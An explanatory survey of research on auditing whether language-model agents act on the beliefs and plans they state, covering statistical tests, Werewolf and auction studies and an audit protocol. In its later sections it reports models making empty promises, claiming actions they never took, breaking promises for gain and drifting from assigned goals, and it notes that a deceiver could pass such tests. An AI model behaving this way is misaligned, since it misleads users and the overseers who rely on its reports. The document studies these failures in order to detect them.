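### A near-rational agent

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turn that question into a statistical test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. An agent sees evidence x about a patient and has to choose an action a. The unknown state θ is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The agent has a belief P(θ | x) and a *utility function* u(a, θ), which gives the value of each action in each state.

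A perfectly rational agent would always choose the action with the highest expected utility. Few real agents are that reliable, so Yamin and colleagues allow for a degree of randomness. Their near-rational agent chooses a set of probabilities λ, one for each action, that maximizes

Σₐ λₐ · EU(a) − C(λ)

where EU(a) is the expected utility of a under the agent's belief. C is a cost that depends only on the probabilities λ. It has to be strictly convex, which ensures that there is always a single best λ. The utilities also have to give belief some work to do, so the relative value of at least two actions must differ between some patients.

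For example, suppose that treating a patient is worth 7 if he is ill and −3 if he is well, and that leaving him alone is worth 0 either way. If the agent thinks he has a probability p of being ill, treatment has an expected utility of 7p − 3(1 − p) = 10p − 3. A perfect maximizer would treat everyone above 30% and nobody below. A common choice of C, the sum of λₐ log λₐ, rewards the agent for spreading its choices. With that cost, it treats a patient 27% of the time at p = 20%, half the time at 30%, 73% of the time at 40% and 95% of the time at 60%.

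Other choices of C represent other kinds of agent, such as one that prepares for the worst of several possible utility functions, or one for which attention takes effort. If C measures distance from a default policy, the agent gives up some utility to stay close to that policy. Developers often train language models with a penalty of this kind.

The auditor doesn't know u or C. Economists who study people's beliefs often assume that their subjects prefer more money to less, and pay them in a way that rewards honest reports. A similar assumption about a language model is hard to justify, and the model is also hard to pay.

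Language models have an advantage over human subjects, because asking a person how likely something is can change what he does next. Yamin and colleagues avoid this effect by asking a model for the probability and the decision in separate conversations that contain the same evidence. They then compare both with the true outcomes, which the model never sees.

### A hundred patients at 30%

If the reported probability is the agent's real belief, it should include all the information about the outcome that the agent uses to decide. The decision should then satisfy the *sufficiency* condition, which means that among patients given the same reported probability, it adds no information about who is ill.

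Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients. It treats 50 of them and leaves the other 50 alone:

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Left alone | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The reports are *calibrated*, because 30% of these patients are ill. Treating half of them isn't odd either, since the agent in the last example does the same at 30%. But that agent would treat ill and well patients at the same rate, because its belief is the same for all of them and nothing else affects its choice. Of the 30 ill patients, about 15 would be treated and 15 untreated. A split as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur by luck less than once in 10,000 tries.

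The model's decisions therefore reveal more than its reports. For an observer who knew only the reports, the best estimate would be 30% for every patient. If she also knew the decisions, she could estimate 50% for the treated patients and 10% for the others. Her average squared error would fall 19%, from 0.21 to 0.17.

The proof that every near-rational agent meets the condition follows the same reasoning. The agent's belief determines its expected utilities, which determine its choice probabilities. Given that belief, these probabilities are the same whether the patient is ill or well, so the choice gives no further information about whether he is ill. The argument doesn't depend on expected utility, so it also works for agents that weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities, as long as the evidence affects their choices only through their beliefs.

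### Why utility can't depend on the evidence

The agent's utility may depend on its action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the evidence x. Without this restriction, any pattern of decisions would pass the test, because we could invent an agent that likes making exactly those decisions. It might get a utility of 1 for each decision that matches the model's and 0 otherwise, without having any beliefs about illness.

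Suppose the model with the 100 patients treats everyone who has a cough and nobody else. It might do this because it believes patients with a cough are more likely to be ill, or because it prefers to treat people who cough. Nobody could tell which from a record of reports, decisions and outcomes. Yamin and colleagues choose to count anything in the model's decisions that predicts illness as part of its belief.

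This test can be unfair to an honest agent. A doctor might sincerely believe that each of the 100 patients has a 30% chance of being ill, and treat the 50 older ones because older people suffer more if the illness goes untreated. If, unknown to her, half of the older patients are ill but only a tenth of the younger ones are, her results will match those in the table. She will fail the test even though she reported exactly what she believed and had a sensible reason for each decision.

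The auditor can make such cases less likely by choosing a decision whose value doesn't vary with the evidence. Age affects how much a patient gains from treatment, but it has less effect on the value of a correct diagnosis. The auditor could also state the payoffs in the question and make them the same for every patient.

The opposite mistake is possible too. If a report is exactly the probability of illness given all the evidence, a decision based on that evidence can't add any information about the illness. An agent with perfectly accurate reports therefore meets the sufficiency condition even if its reports have nothing to do with its decisions.

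### Choices that move with the report

The other condition is *monotonicity*. If there are only two actions and treatment is more valuable for ill patients than for well ones, the agent should never treat less often when it reports a higher probability of illness.

To see why, let q be the agent's choice probabilities at belief p, and let q′ be its choice probabilities at a higher belief p′. The agent preferred q to q′ at p, and it preferred q′ to q at p′. Written out as inequalities and added together, these two facts cancel every cost term and leave

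Σₐ (q′ₐ − qₐ) · dₐ ≥ 0

where dₐ = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), the amount by which action a is worth more when the patient is ill than when he is well. As the reported risk rises, the agent's choices have to shift toward actions with a higher d.

Since the auditor doesn't know d, Yamin and colleagues search for the values that fit best. They sort the reports into five groups from lowest to highest and calculate how often the model takes each action in each group. They then look for the d, scaled to run from 0 to 1, that maximizes the *margin*, which is the smallest step from one group to the next.

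An example with three groups shows the calculation. The model can diagnose the patient as ill, diagnose him as well, or defer:

| Reported risk | Says "ill" | Defers | Says "well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| High | 60% | 30% | 10% |

If "ill" has a d of 1, "well" has a d of 0 and deferral has some value w in between, the average d is 0.1 + 0.3w in the low group, 0.2 + 0.5w in the middle group and 0.6 + 0.3w in the high group. The steps between groups are therefore 0.1 + 0.2w and 0.4 − 0.2w. The smaller step is largest when w is 0.75, where both steps are 0.25. No other arrangement of values does better, so the margin is 0.25. A negative margin would mean that no utility function could explain the choices.

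This test is lenient because it allows any utilities. A model that treats patients less often the more likely they are to be ill would pass, since its utilities could favor treating healthy people.

### The theorem

Both conditions hold for every near-rational agent that reports its real beliefs. Yamin and colleagues also prove a converse. If the reports, decisions and outcomes meet both conditions, there is an agent that truly believes what the model reports, maximizes utility minus a cost, and produces the same pattern. The proof uses a theorem by Rockafellar to construct a suitable cost function C from the monotonicity condition. The sufficiency condition then guarantees that an agent choosing from its belief alone will match the outcomes as well as the reports.

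For this converse, C only has to be convex, not strictly convex. This weaker condition allows perfect maximizers, for whom C is zero, and it also makes a margin of zero enough.

So the two conditions are necessary and sufficient. An auditor who knows nothing about the agent's utilities, and has only its reports and decisions in this task and the true outcomes, can't find a further test that every such agent would pass and some other pattern would fail. A model that passes is indistinguishable from some agent that holds the reported belief, but it may not hold that belief itself. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

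An agent can also pass more simply, by reporting random numbers and acting at random. Yamin and colleagues use this example to show that sufficiency isn't enough. The agent's actions are unrelated to the outcome, so it meets the sufficiency condition without acting on any belief. It also meets the monotonicity condition, because choice probabilities that never change never move in the wrong direction. It even fits the original definition, with a C that penalizes any departure from its usual mix of actions too heavily for the departure to be worthwhile. An auditor should therefore also check that the model's choices change with its reports, and a margin clearly above zero is evidence that they do.

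### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tried the test on four diagnoses. They took the data for structural heart disease from hospital records with electrocardiograms and the data for diabetes from a telephone health survey. For fever in children and colic in crying infants, they used probability models that a pediatrics expert had built.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. Each task had 200 cases, and they asked each model every question five times. A typical case described a man between 50 and 69, in hospital, with a certain abnormality on his electrocardiogram. One prompt asked for the probability that he had a particular disease. A separate prompt asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model answered that it couldn't decide, they counted this as deferring.

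They measured sufficiency in two ways. One was an estimate of *mutual information*, which is zero if the decision adds nothing about the outcome once the report is known. The other used a *random forest*, a prediction method that averages many decision trees. They trained one forest to predict the outcome from the report alone and another to predict it from the report and the decision, then tested both on patients they had left out of the training. The table gives the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the squared error, with 95% intervals in brackets. (The forest figure for Llama on diabetes follows from the averages in the paper.)

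| Task | Model | Mutual information | Forest improvement, % | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | GPT-5 minimal | 0.15 | 18.4 [1.0, 31.7] | 0.104 [0.012, 0.168] |
| Heart | GPT-5 high | 0.08 | 9.9 [2.9, 17.8] | 0.059 [0.000, 0.160] |
| Heart | Llama | 0.07 | 14.6 [6.2, 22.6] | 0.042 [0.005, 0.068] |
| Heart | DeepSeek | 0.07 | 22.4 [9.6, 33.0] | 0.192 [0.117, 0.205] |
| Crying | GPT-5 minimal | 0.22 | 6.3 [−0.4, 11.4] | 0.050 [0.001, 0.117] |
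| Crying | GPT-5 high | 0.19 | 6.9 [2.2, 10.7] | 0.059 [0.003, 0.120] |
| Crying | Llama | 0.42 | 11.1 [2.4, 20.3] | 0.266 [0.217, 0.317] |
| Crying | DeepSeek | 0.17 | −3.5 [−6.2, −0.6] | 0.097 [0.034, 0.142] |
| Fever | GPT-5 minimal | 0.14 | −0.1 [−0.2, 0.1] | 0.053 [0.000, 0.082] |
| Fever | GPT-5 high | 0.09 | 1.9 [0.3, 3.3] | 0.103 [0.001, 0.194] |
| Fever | Llama | 0.33 | 5.0 [−1.3, 10.7] | −0.011 [−0.018, −0.005] |
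| Fever | DeepSeek | 0.21 | 1.5 [−3.7, 6.5] | 0.148 [0.078, 0.175] |
| Diabetes | GPT-5 minimal | 0.02 | 0.0 [0.0, 0.0] | 0.000 [0.000, 0.032] |
| Diabetes | GPT-5 high | 0.05 | 0.9 [−0.3, 1.9] | 0.031 [0.000, 0.049] |
| Diabetes | Llama | 0.27 | 30.1 [20.6, 39.0] | 0.000 [0.000, 0.003] |
| Diabetes | DeepSeek | 0.04 | 0.0 [−0.1, 0.0] | 0.010 [0.000, 0.028] |

The models did fairly well on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 pairs of task and model, the whole interval for the margin is above zero. In six more, the interval starts at zero, which the theorem allows. Only Llama on fever clearly fails, and not by much. All four margins for diabetes are close to zero, so that task provides little evidence that the reports guide the decisions.

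Sufficiency is harder to judge. All 16 intervals for mutual information are above zero, and Yamin and colleagues conclude that every model fails in every task. But the forest's intervals are entirely above zero for only eight of the 16 pairs of model and task: all four for heart disease, two for crying, one for fever and one for diabetes. Seven intervals include zero, and the interval for DeepSeek on crying is entirely below it.

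Yamin and colleagues also say that the failures are small for the strongest models, which seems right on average. Adding the decision improved the forest's predictions by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. But half of Llama's average comes from diabetes. For heart disease, adding DeepSeek's decision improved the predictions by 22%, the most of the four models and more than in the example of the 100 patients.

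### Why the two measures disagree

The forest may have missed some real failures. With only 200 patients per task, adding the decision can make the forest fit chance patterns in the training data and predict worse. This must have happened for DeepSeek on crying, because an ideal predictor could ignore the decision and do no worse than without it. Yamin and colleagues also limited the size of the trees to prevent overfitting, which makes weak patterns harder to find. An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't show that the reports are sufficient.

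But this can't easily explain the whole gap. Among patients with the same report, an ideal predictor that knew the decision would reduce its squared error by a fraction at least as large as the mutual information in nats, the usual unit. In the example of the 100 patients, the mutual information is 0.10 and the reduction is 19%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning has an estimate of 0.14 for fever, so knowing the decision should reduce the error by roughly 14% or more, but the forest showed no improvement.

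The estimates of mutual information are probably too high. Knowing for certain who is ill adds at most 0.69 nats, and Llama's estimate for crying is 0.42. An estimate that high would mean that Llama's decisions nearly reveal which infants have colic, but adding them improved the forest's predictions by only 11%.

One likely cause is that each patient appears in the data five times with the same outcome. The method estimates mutual information by comparing each entry with its three nearest neighbors. Suppose two patients both have reports near 30%. One is ill and the model treats him all five times, while the other is well and the model leaves him alone all five times. Treatment then perfectly predicts illness in ten entries, but these come from only two patients, so the match could easily be a coincidence. For the forest, Yamin and colleagues kept all five entries for a patient together so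 that none could help predict another. They describe no such precaution for the mutual information. One could check for this by shuffling the decisions among patients with similar reports, moving each patient's five decisions together, and seeing how high the estimate gets by chance.

So the evidence of failure is strong for eight of the pairs, where both measures agree, and inconclusive for the rest.

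Even a real failure may have an innocent cause, because the models' reports are noisy. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question about the same patient, the answers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on average. Suppose a model correctly believes that half of its patients have a 20% chance of being ill and the other half a 40% chance, but each report is randomly 10 points too high or too low. Patients with a report of 30% are then an even mixture of both groups. If the model treats only the patients it believes have a 40% chance, its decisions will give information about who is ill that its reports don't, even though it is perfectly coherent and hides nothing. Averaging several reports for each patient would reduce this effect. Smolin and Wilder go further and assume that any single answer reflects a belief only roughly, so they infer the belief from many different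 answers about the same case.

Bad calibration, however, can't be the cause. If a model always reports 60% when its belief is 30%, an observer can translate its reports back, and the decisions add exactly as much information as before. Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the reports anyway, and the estimated mutual information rose in 15 of the 16 pairs. They used isotonic regression, which often gives neighboring reports the same value. This may have discarded some information in the original reports, leaving more for the decisions to add.

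Llama's reports moved by about 22 points when the prompt said they would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest probabilities. The other models' reports changed about as much as they did when the same question was repeated. An auditor of Llama would have to decide whether to test the reports it gives with or without the scoring rule in the prompt.

### Probabilities that should add up

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the reported probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% chance of being obese, a 50% chance of diabetes if he is obese and a 20% chance if he isn't. By the *law of iterated expectation*, his overall chance of diabetes has to be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. If the model gives 30% when asked directly, that is eight points lower than its other answers imply.

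The models were usually much less consistent than a random forest that Yamin and colleagues trained on the true probabilities. No model was best across all the tasks, and those that did well on the tests of reports against decisions didn't necessarily do well here.

The two kinds of test detect different faults. The agent in the example might use its figure of 30% for every decision about diabetes and never consider obesity separately. It would then pass the test against decisions, because its report explains what it does, even though its beliefs are inconsistent with each other.

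### No term for intention

The framework has terms for beliefs, utilities and choices, but none for intentions, and utilities can't take the place of intentions. If uploading the report and sending it by courier are equally good, the agent's beliefs and utilities don't settle which it will do. An intention does settle it, and also affects what the agent does afterwards, such as preparing the file or turning down other work. The test looks at one decision at a time, so it doesn't capture either effect.

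A test of the theorem's two conditions would miss an agent that makes promises regardless of the probabilities it reports. Suppose the unknown state is whether the client has the report by Friday. An auditor asks the report agent for the probability of this in one conversation, and in another asks whether it will promise delivery by Friday. The auditor repeats both questions for a hundred different reports. If the agent always promises, even when it puts the chance of delivery at 1%, its choices never vary. They therefore add no information about the outcome and never move in the wrong direction, so the agent meets both conditions.

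The auditor could assume that the agent values a promise more when it can keep that promise. An agent that promised more often as delivery became less likely would then fail the test. The agent that always promises would still pass, because it might care more about pleasing the client than about keeping its word.

The logics of belief and intention don't translate easily into probabilities, because in them an agent either believes that the report won't arrive or it doesn't. If we count every outcome with a probability above zero as a world in B, the agent believes that the report won't arrive only when it gives delivery no chance at all. An agent that intends delivery but gives it a 1% chance therefore doesn't violate the principle INTEND p → ¬BEL ¬p. An auditor who wants to count this as a violation has to choose a threshold, such as 5%, below which an agent counts as believing that delivery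 will fail.

Even with a threshold, a promise isn't the same as an intention. To test intention, the auditor would need a third kind of answer, in which the agent states its plan, and a record of what the agent does next. The auditor could then check the record for the signs of intention Bratman described, such as a search for another route when the server fails.

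## Do language-model agents act on the beliefs and plans they state?

Researchers have compared what language models say they believe or plan with what they then do in medical decisions, auctions, games and office tasks, but they count very different things as violations. To test the report agent, an auditor needs to compare a belief and an intention about the same outcome, which most of these experiments don't do.

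### One belief behind many decisions

A model's belief about whether a patient is ill should affect everything it says or decides about that patient. Smolin and Wilder tested this by giving each model 16 prompts about the same case. One asked for a probability, two for a rating in one of five categories, and 13 for a decision. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average.

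They assume that behind the 16 answers to a case there is a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. The chance of each decision rises with z:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β on some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability.

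A model fails this test if one hidden number can't predict its answers, so no single answer counts as a violation. To score the predictions, Smolin and Wilder took pairs of cases that the model had answered differently and calculated how often the prediction put them in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

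The prompts also described the same choice in different ways. One gave a rule to screen a patient if his chance of illness was at least 20%. Another made a missed case four times as bad as a needless screening, and a third offered a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one if he wasn't. All three imply a threshold of 20%. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the intended thresholds, but weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet. A dislike of risk could explain this, so it isn't necessarily a fault.

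In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction their beliefs imply. This is a better test because a dislike of risk can't explain a bet in the wrong direction. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. An agent that gives rain a 60% chance may buy the ticket or refuse to gamble, but it shouldn't bet against rain. Smolin and Wilder cite the study as evidence that models' stated beliefs and actions conflict, though they find that outwardly incompatible answers are much rarer in the most capable models.

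Smolin and Wilder's results could reflect good performance without any lasting belief. Two competent doctors who examine the same patient separately will mostly agree, and a model that works out every answer from scratch could agree with itself for the same reason. Another of their experiments partly answers this objection. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, and questioned the model after each piece. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different pieces. Since the case was the same, the extra agreement must have come from the reasoning.

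About half the variation in the probabilities a model gave for one case came from which piece of reasoning it had written first. A model can therefore reach different beliefs from the same facts in two fresh conversations, and an auditor who compares the conversations may find a conflict that does not appear within either one.

Smolin and Wilder also repeated Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency test, which checks whether decisions contain information about the outcome that beliefs don't. The most capable models had average violations below 5% on Smolin and Wilder's scale. This seems much better than Yamin and colleagues' results, but Smolin and Wilder's version of the test was easier to pass. They inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, so the belief already contained some of the information in the decision.

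### Changing the stated belief

A stated belief can predict a decision without affecting it. A researcher can test for an effect by changing the statement and seeing whether the decision changes.

In *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning, inserted words of either confidence or doubt, and let the model continue. It could then answer the question itself or delegate it to a tool. In all 18 combinations of open-weight model and task, models delegated more often after words of doubt than after words of confidence, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points.

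An agent that acts on a belief about its own ability should delegate the problems it can't solve. But here, the model's ability to solve a problem alone was only weakly related to whether the inserted words changed its decision. The words may have worked as a hint about what to do next, without changing what the model believed about itself.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment with agents that move around a simple grid. When the researchers gave an agent the reasoning from a different decision and made it act immediately, its action followed the borrowed reasoning. They also found that some failures came from how agents acted on the information they had, rather than from missing information. Reported uncertainty fell as an agent approached a decision, but individual changes in belief didn't consistently explain changes in its preferred action.

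In both experiments the altered text was part of the conversation in which the model acted, so an auditor who elicits a belief in one conversation and watches the agent in another can't assume that the belief has the same influence there. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first measured a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions it had to answer, and later asked the same questions with the option to abstain. This order is useful because the option to abstain couldn't have influenced the first measurement.

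### Supplied beliefs in a game of Werewolf

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents beliefs instead of asking for them. In their version of Werewolf, three werewolves play against six other players, who don't know who the werewolves are. A separate program estimated the probability that each player had each role, and updated these estimates by fixed rules after claims, votes and deaths. In some games, the agents saw a summary of the estimates before they acted. Gao and colleagues counted an action as matching the belief if its target was the program's top suspect.

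| Who saw the beliefs | Games | Games the good side won | Actions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | not reported |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 20.7% |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 9.2% |

The first two groups of games used the same 200 random seeds. With the beliefs, the good side won 58 games that it had lost without them, and lost 21 that it had won without them. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet only about a fifth of the actions matched the beliefs.

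That low figure comes partly from the werewolves, who know one another. A werewolf's top suspect is usually a teammate, whom it has good reason to spare. When only the good side saw the beliefs, the match rate was 37%. A random choice among eight other players would match one time in eight, and somewhat more often once players have died.

Even the 37% doesn't measure how often agents act on their own beliefs, because the beliefs came from the program. An agent could read the summary, disagree with it and vote for the player it suspected instead. To test for consistency, one would ask a copy of each agent which player it suspects most, then compare the answer with the original agent's vote. Smolin and Wilder's Werewolf task comes closer to this, though its votes were hypothetical and concerned recorded games.

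Gao and colleagues leave open why the good side won more often. Showing the beliefs only to the werewolves seemed to help the good side more than showing them only to the good side, though the two intervals overlap. In the games without beliefs, they emptied the belief section but kept the rest of the prompt, so the empty section may itself have affected play.

The supplied beliefs could also have helped without changing an agent's main target. Without them, the witch, a player who can poison somebody once, used her poison in 29 games and poisoned someone on her own side in 22 of them. With them, she used it in 11 games and hit her own side in four. The beliefs may have made her more cautious, although the numbers are small. Telling agents more firmly to follow the top suspect raised the rate of matching only from 25% to 28% and didn't improve the results.

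### From a survey to a conversation

An agent's attitudes should also carry over from one setting to another. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) surveyed each agent about a topic, such as taxes or remote work, and about how open it was to persuasion. They then paired the agents to discuss the topic. Another model scored how far each pair agreed by the end, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The agents ran on nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters.

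Mooney and colleagues drew their predictions from theories of human behavior and counted a conversation as a violation if it didn't fit them. The simplest prediction held for Gemma 3 12B, the model they describe in most detail. Its agents scored 3.76 on average when their survey answers were the same and 1.90 when the answers were as far apart as possible.

The finer predictions failed, with at most one of the nine models passing each test. Two agents who both liked something reached a score of 4.8, but two who both disliked it reached only 2.6, although a shared dislike should produce as much agreement as a shared liking. Telling agents to take a firm stance should have pushed opponents further apart, but it raised their agreement by 0.20. Among the most strongly opposed pairs, the least open agents agreed the most.

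A trained habit of agreeing with the other speaker could explain why opponents agreed too much. The low score for shared dislikes may have a different cause. Two agents who both complain about taxes can sound as if they disagree, and the judge, itself a language model, may have misread them. The prompts also gave the agents demographic profiles and sometimes told them how strongly to hold an opinion, so an agent that departs from its survey answers may be playing its assigned role badly rather than acting against a belief of its own.

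These results don't show an inconsistency between belief and intention, because an agent can dislike a tax without intending to argue about it. It may also have changed its mind during the conversation, which a second survey afterwards could reveal. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) rely less on theories about people because they take their prediction from the model's own statement. They have a model choose between two options with graded attributes and compare its choices with the attribute it says mattered most.

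### Beliefs that contradict one another

The logical tests of earlier decades need sentences in a formal language, so a language model's writing has to be translated before they can be applied. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system that does this. Three agents supply food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. Before acting, each writes down its beliefs about where it is, what it is carrying and what the districts need. The system translates these beliefs into a logic program, and a solver called Clingo checks them for contradictions. If it finds one, the agent receives an explanation and may revise its beliefs, with up to three attempts.

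Kostka and Chudziak report that this prevented some logical errors but that the vagueness of ordinary language limited how well it worked. They measure success by the health of the districts and don't report how many contradictions the solver found or how often the translation was wrong. The results therefore don't show how often the agents contradicted themselves.

Translation errors can produce contradictions. Suppose the report agent writes "the server is down" and "the server will be up on Monday". A translation that leaves out the times makes the server both down and up. The solver also reports faults such as *unsafe variables*, which are errors in how a rule in the program uses its variables, not faults in the agent's beliefs. Even if the translator introduces a conflict in only one sentence out of a hundred, independently each time, a list of 20 sentences has an 18% chance of containing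 a false contradiction.

An auditor can estimate this rate by giving the translator lists that people have already found consistent and counting the contradictions that appear. Having a person read the few original sentences behind each contradiction also helps. Errors can also hide contradictions, so the auditor should include some lists known to be inconsistent.

Tests that use probabilities avoid translation but have to deal with noise. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) checked models' probabilities against equations that any coherent set must satisfy. The answers often violated the equations, in systematic ways that resemble human errors. When they repeated a question, the answers varied most for events of middling probability. Such variation can make a coherent agent look incoherent. If an agent gives rain a 50% chance, but each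 report varies with a standard deviation of ten points, its reports for "rain" and "no rain" will miss a total of 100% by at least ten points about half the time. The systematic errors are better evidence of incoherence, because random variation alone would tend to cancel out over many questions.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models each question several times, using only questions where a contradiction could not be explained by ambiguity or indifference. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves. Models fine-tuned on narrow data, which safety researchers often use as test subjects, typically contradicted themselves much more often, even on introspection and AI safety. An auditor therefore has to measure the rate of self-contradiction separately for each model.

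### Doing what one announced

The evidence that models carry out an immediate plan is fairly strong. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studies sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In 80–93% of cases, the model stated a dollar amount in its plan, and these amounts had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the actual bids. The average gap between the planned and actual bids ranged from $0.28 for Gemma and GPT-4o to $0.82 for Claude.

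The main problem was the plans themselves. Plans that ignored the item's value led to the largest errors, with bids averaging $4.84 too low. So an agent can follow its stated plan exactly and still do badly, and a test that only compares plans with actions would not detect this.

Some reports of agents acting against their stated decisions may result from how researchers identify those decisions. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compares the decision a model states with the action it takes. When a program searched the model's free text for decision phrases, the two seemed to differ in 26.4% of cases for Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and 22.0% for Google's Flash-Lite. When the models had to mark their decision with an explicit tag, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

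If a plan is still in the conversation when the model acts, following it may take little more than copying a number. Following such a plan is weaker evidence about plans that have to last for days or survive a change of subject. Models may also break promises when doing so benefits them, as in work by Shi and others cited in *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Such a model may never have intended to keep its promise, in which case it was insincere, not incoherent.

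### Keeping a goal and giving it up

An agent whose goal fades during a long task would violate Cohen and Levesque's rules for giving up goals. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, has agents make investments over a series of simulated quarters and examines the goals they state at the end. Another model classifies each stated goal as the one set by the agent's instructions, a competing goal such as maximizing profits, or a mixture.

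In one setting, where the only pressure came from switching the goal during the task, nearly all the agents that had drifted stated a mixture of the two goals. GPT-4o mini was the only model that ever named the competing goal alone. A mixture may be a sensible response to conflicting instructions. For example, an agent told to minimize emissions might also mention that stakeholders want profits. The agent's answer could also summarize what it has just done rather than state the goal that guided it.

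A goal that the agent hasn't written down is even harder to test. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of twenty questions in which a model must secretly choose an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. Two answers that can't both be true of any one object count as a contradiction. But a model that wrote nothing down may never have chosen an object. It can give whatever answers fit the conversation so far, and several objects may remain possible until the end. Similarly, a report agent that seems to abandon an unwritten plan may never have had one.

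Tang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the report agent's problem. They call a promise *empty* if the agent has no way to carry it out, either through its tools or through the way it runs. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes makes an empty promise when it says "I'll remind you tomorrow". The researchers sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services to four open models with 8–14 billion parameters.

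When the models had no tools and no information about how they ran, 45.9% of replies failed: 37.2% made empty promises, and the other 8.7% claimed that the model had done something it hadn't. Only 4.4% of replies from GPT-6.1 Sol failed, though it also judged the replies, including its own. The automatic check flagged too many replies as failures. After correcting for this with human labels, Tang and colleagues still estimated that the open models had a failure rate of at least 31.5%.

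These models may not have known that they couldn't act later, in which case their promises didn't conflict with their beliefs. In another set of runs, the prompt stated that the model ran only when the user sent a message and couldn't act in between. The failure rate fell to 25.0% for the open models and 1.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The replies that still failed promised or claimed something the prompt had ruled out.

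This is suggestive, but a model can receive information without using it, and the benchmark doesn't include questions about what the models believe. An auditor could keep the same prompt and ask in a fresh conversation, "Will you be able to contact me tomorrow?" If the model answers no there but still promises a reminder in the original conversation, ignorance is a much less plausible explanation for the promise.

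When the agent had a scheduling tool, it could keep its promise only by calling it. It made no call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details such as a time. Telling the models how they ran did not reduce this rate. The agent could have carried out the plan but took no step toward it, which is evidence against a real intention on Bratman's account.

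These results concern whether an agent takes on a goal it can't achieve. They don't show whether it would drop a goal it was already pursuing after learning that the goal had become impossible, as Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent must. Each request also concerns one task, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent adopts plans that are possible separately but not together. An auditor could test this by giving an agent a budget for any two of three events, asking it to arrange all three, and checking whether it notices the shortfall before it starts spending.

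### A protocol for the Friday report

An auditor can combine several of these methods to test the report agent. The auditor first writes 100 short histories. In each one, the agent agrees on Monday to send a client a report by Friday. On Wednesday, it learns that the report can go out only by mail and that the mail server will be down until the following Monday. The histories differ in the client, the report and the wording, so that one odd phrase can't determine the result.

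The auditor then starts four fresh conversations from each history, identical except for the final question:

| Conversation | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Do you intend to send this report by Friday?" | Yes / No / Undecided |
| A′ | The same question as in A | The same as in A |
| B | "Will this report go out by Friday?" | It will / It won't / Not sure |
| B′ | The same question as in B | The same as in B |

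The agent tags its answer so the auditor doesn't have to guess what it decided. The auditor compares conversations A and B, which contradict each other only if the agent answers "yes" in A and "it won't" in B. Under the asymmetry thesis, "not sure" doesn't count as a contradiction.

Suppose 34 of the 100 pairs contain a contradiction. Some of these may come from careless answers, and conversations A′ and B′ measure how common those are. Each conversation includes its own reasoning, so the repeats also capture the variation that Smolin and Wilder found between pieces of reasoning. Suppose the answer changes between A and A′ in eight histories and between B and B′ in six. The calculation then has three steps:

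1. If careless answers are rare, a change usually means that one of the two answers was careless. So about 4% of the answers to the first question are careless, and about 3% of the answers to the second.
2. If the agent's usual answers are coherent, a contradiction between A and B requires at least one careless answer. This happens in at most about 7% of pairs.
3. The excess over noise is therefore at least 34 − 7 = 27 percentage points.

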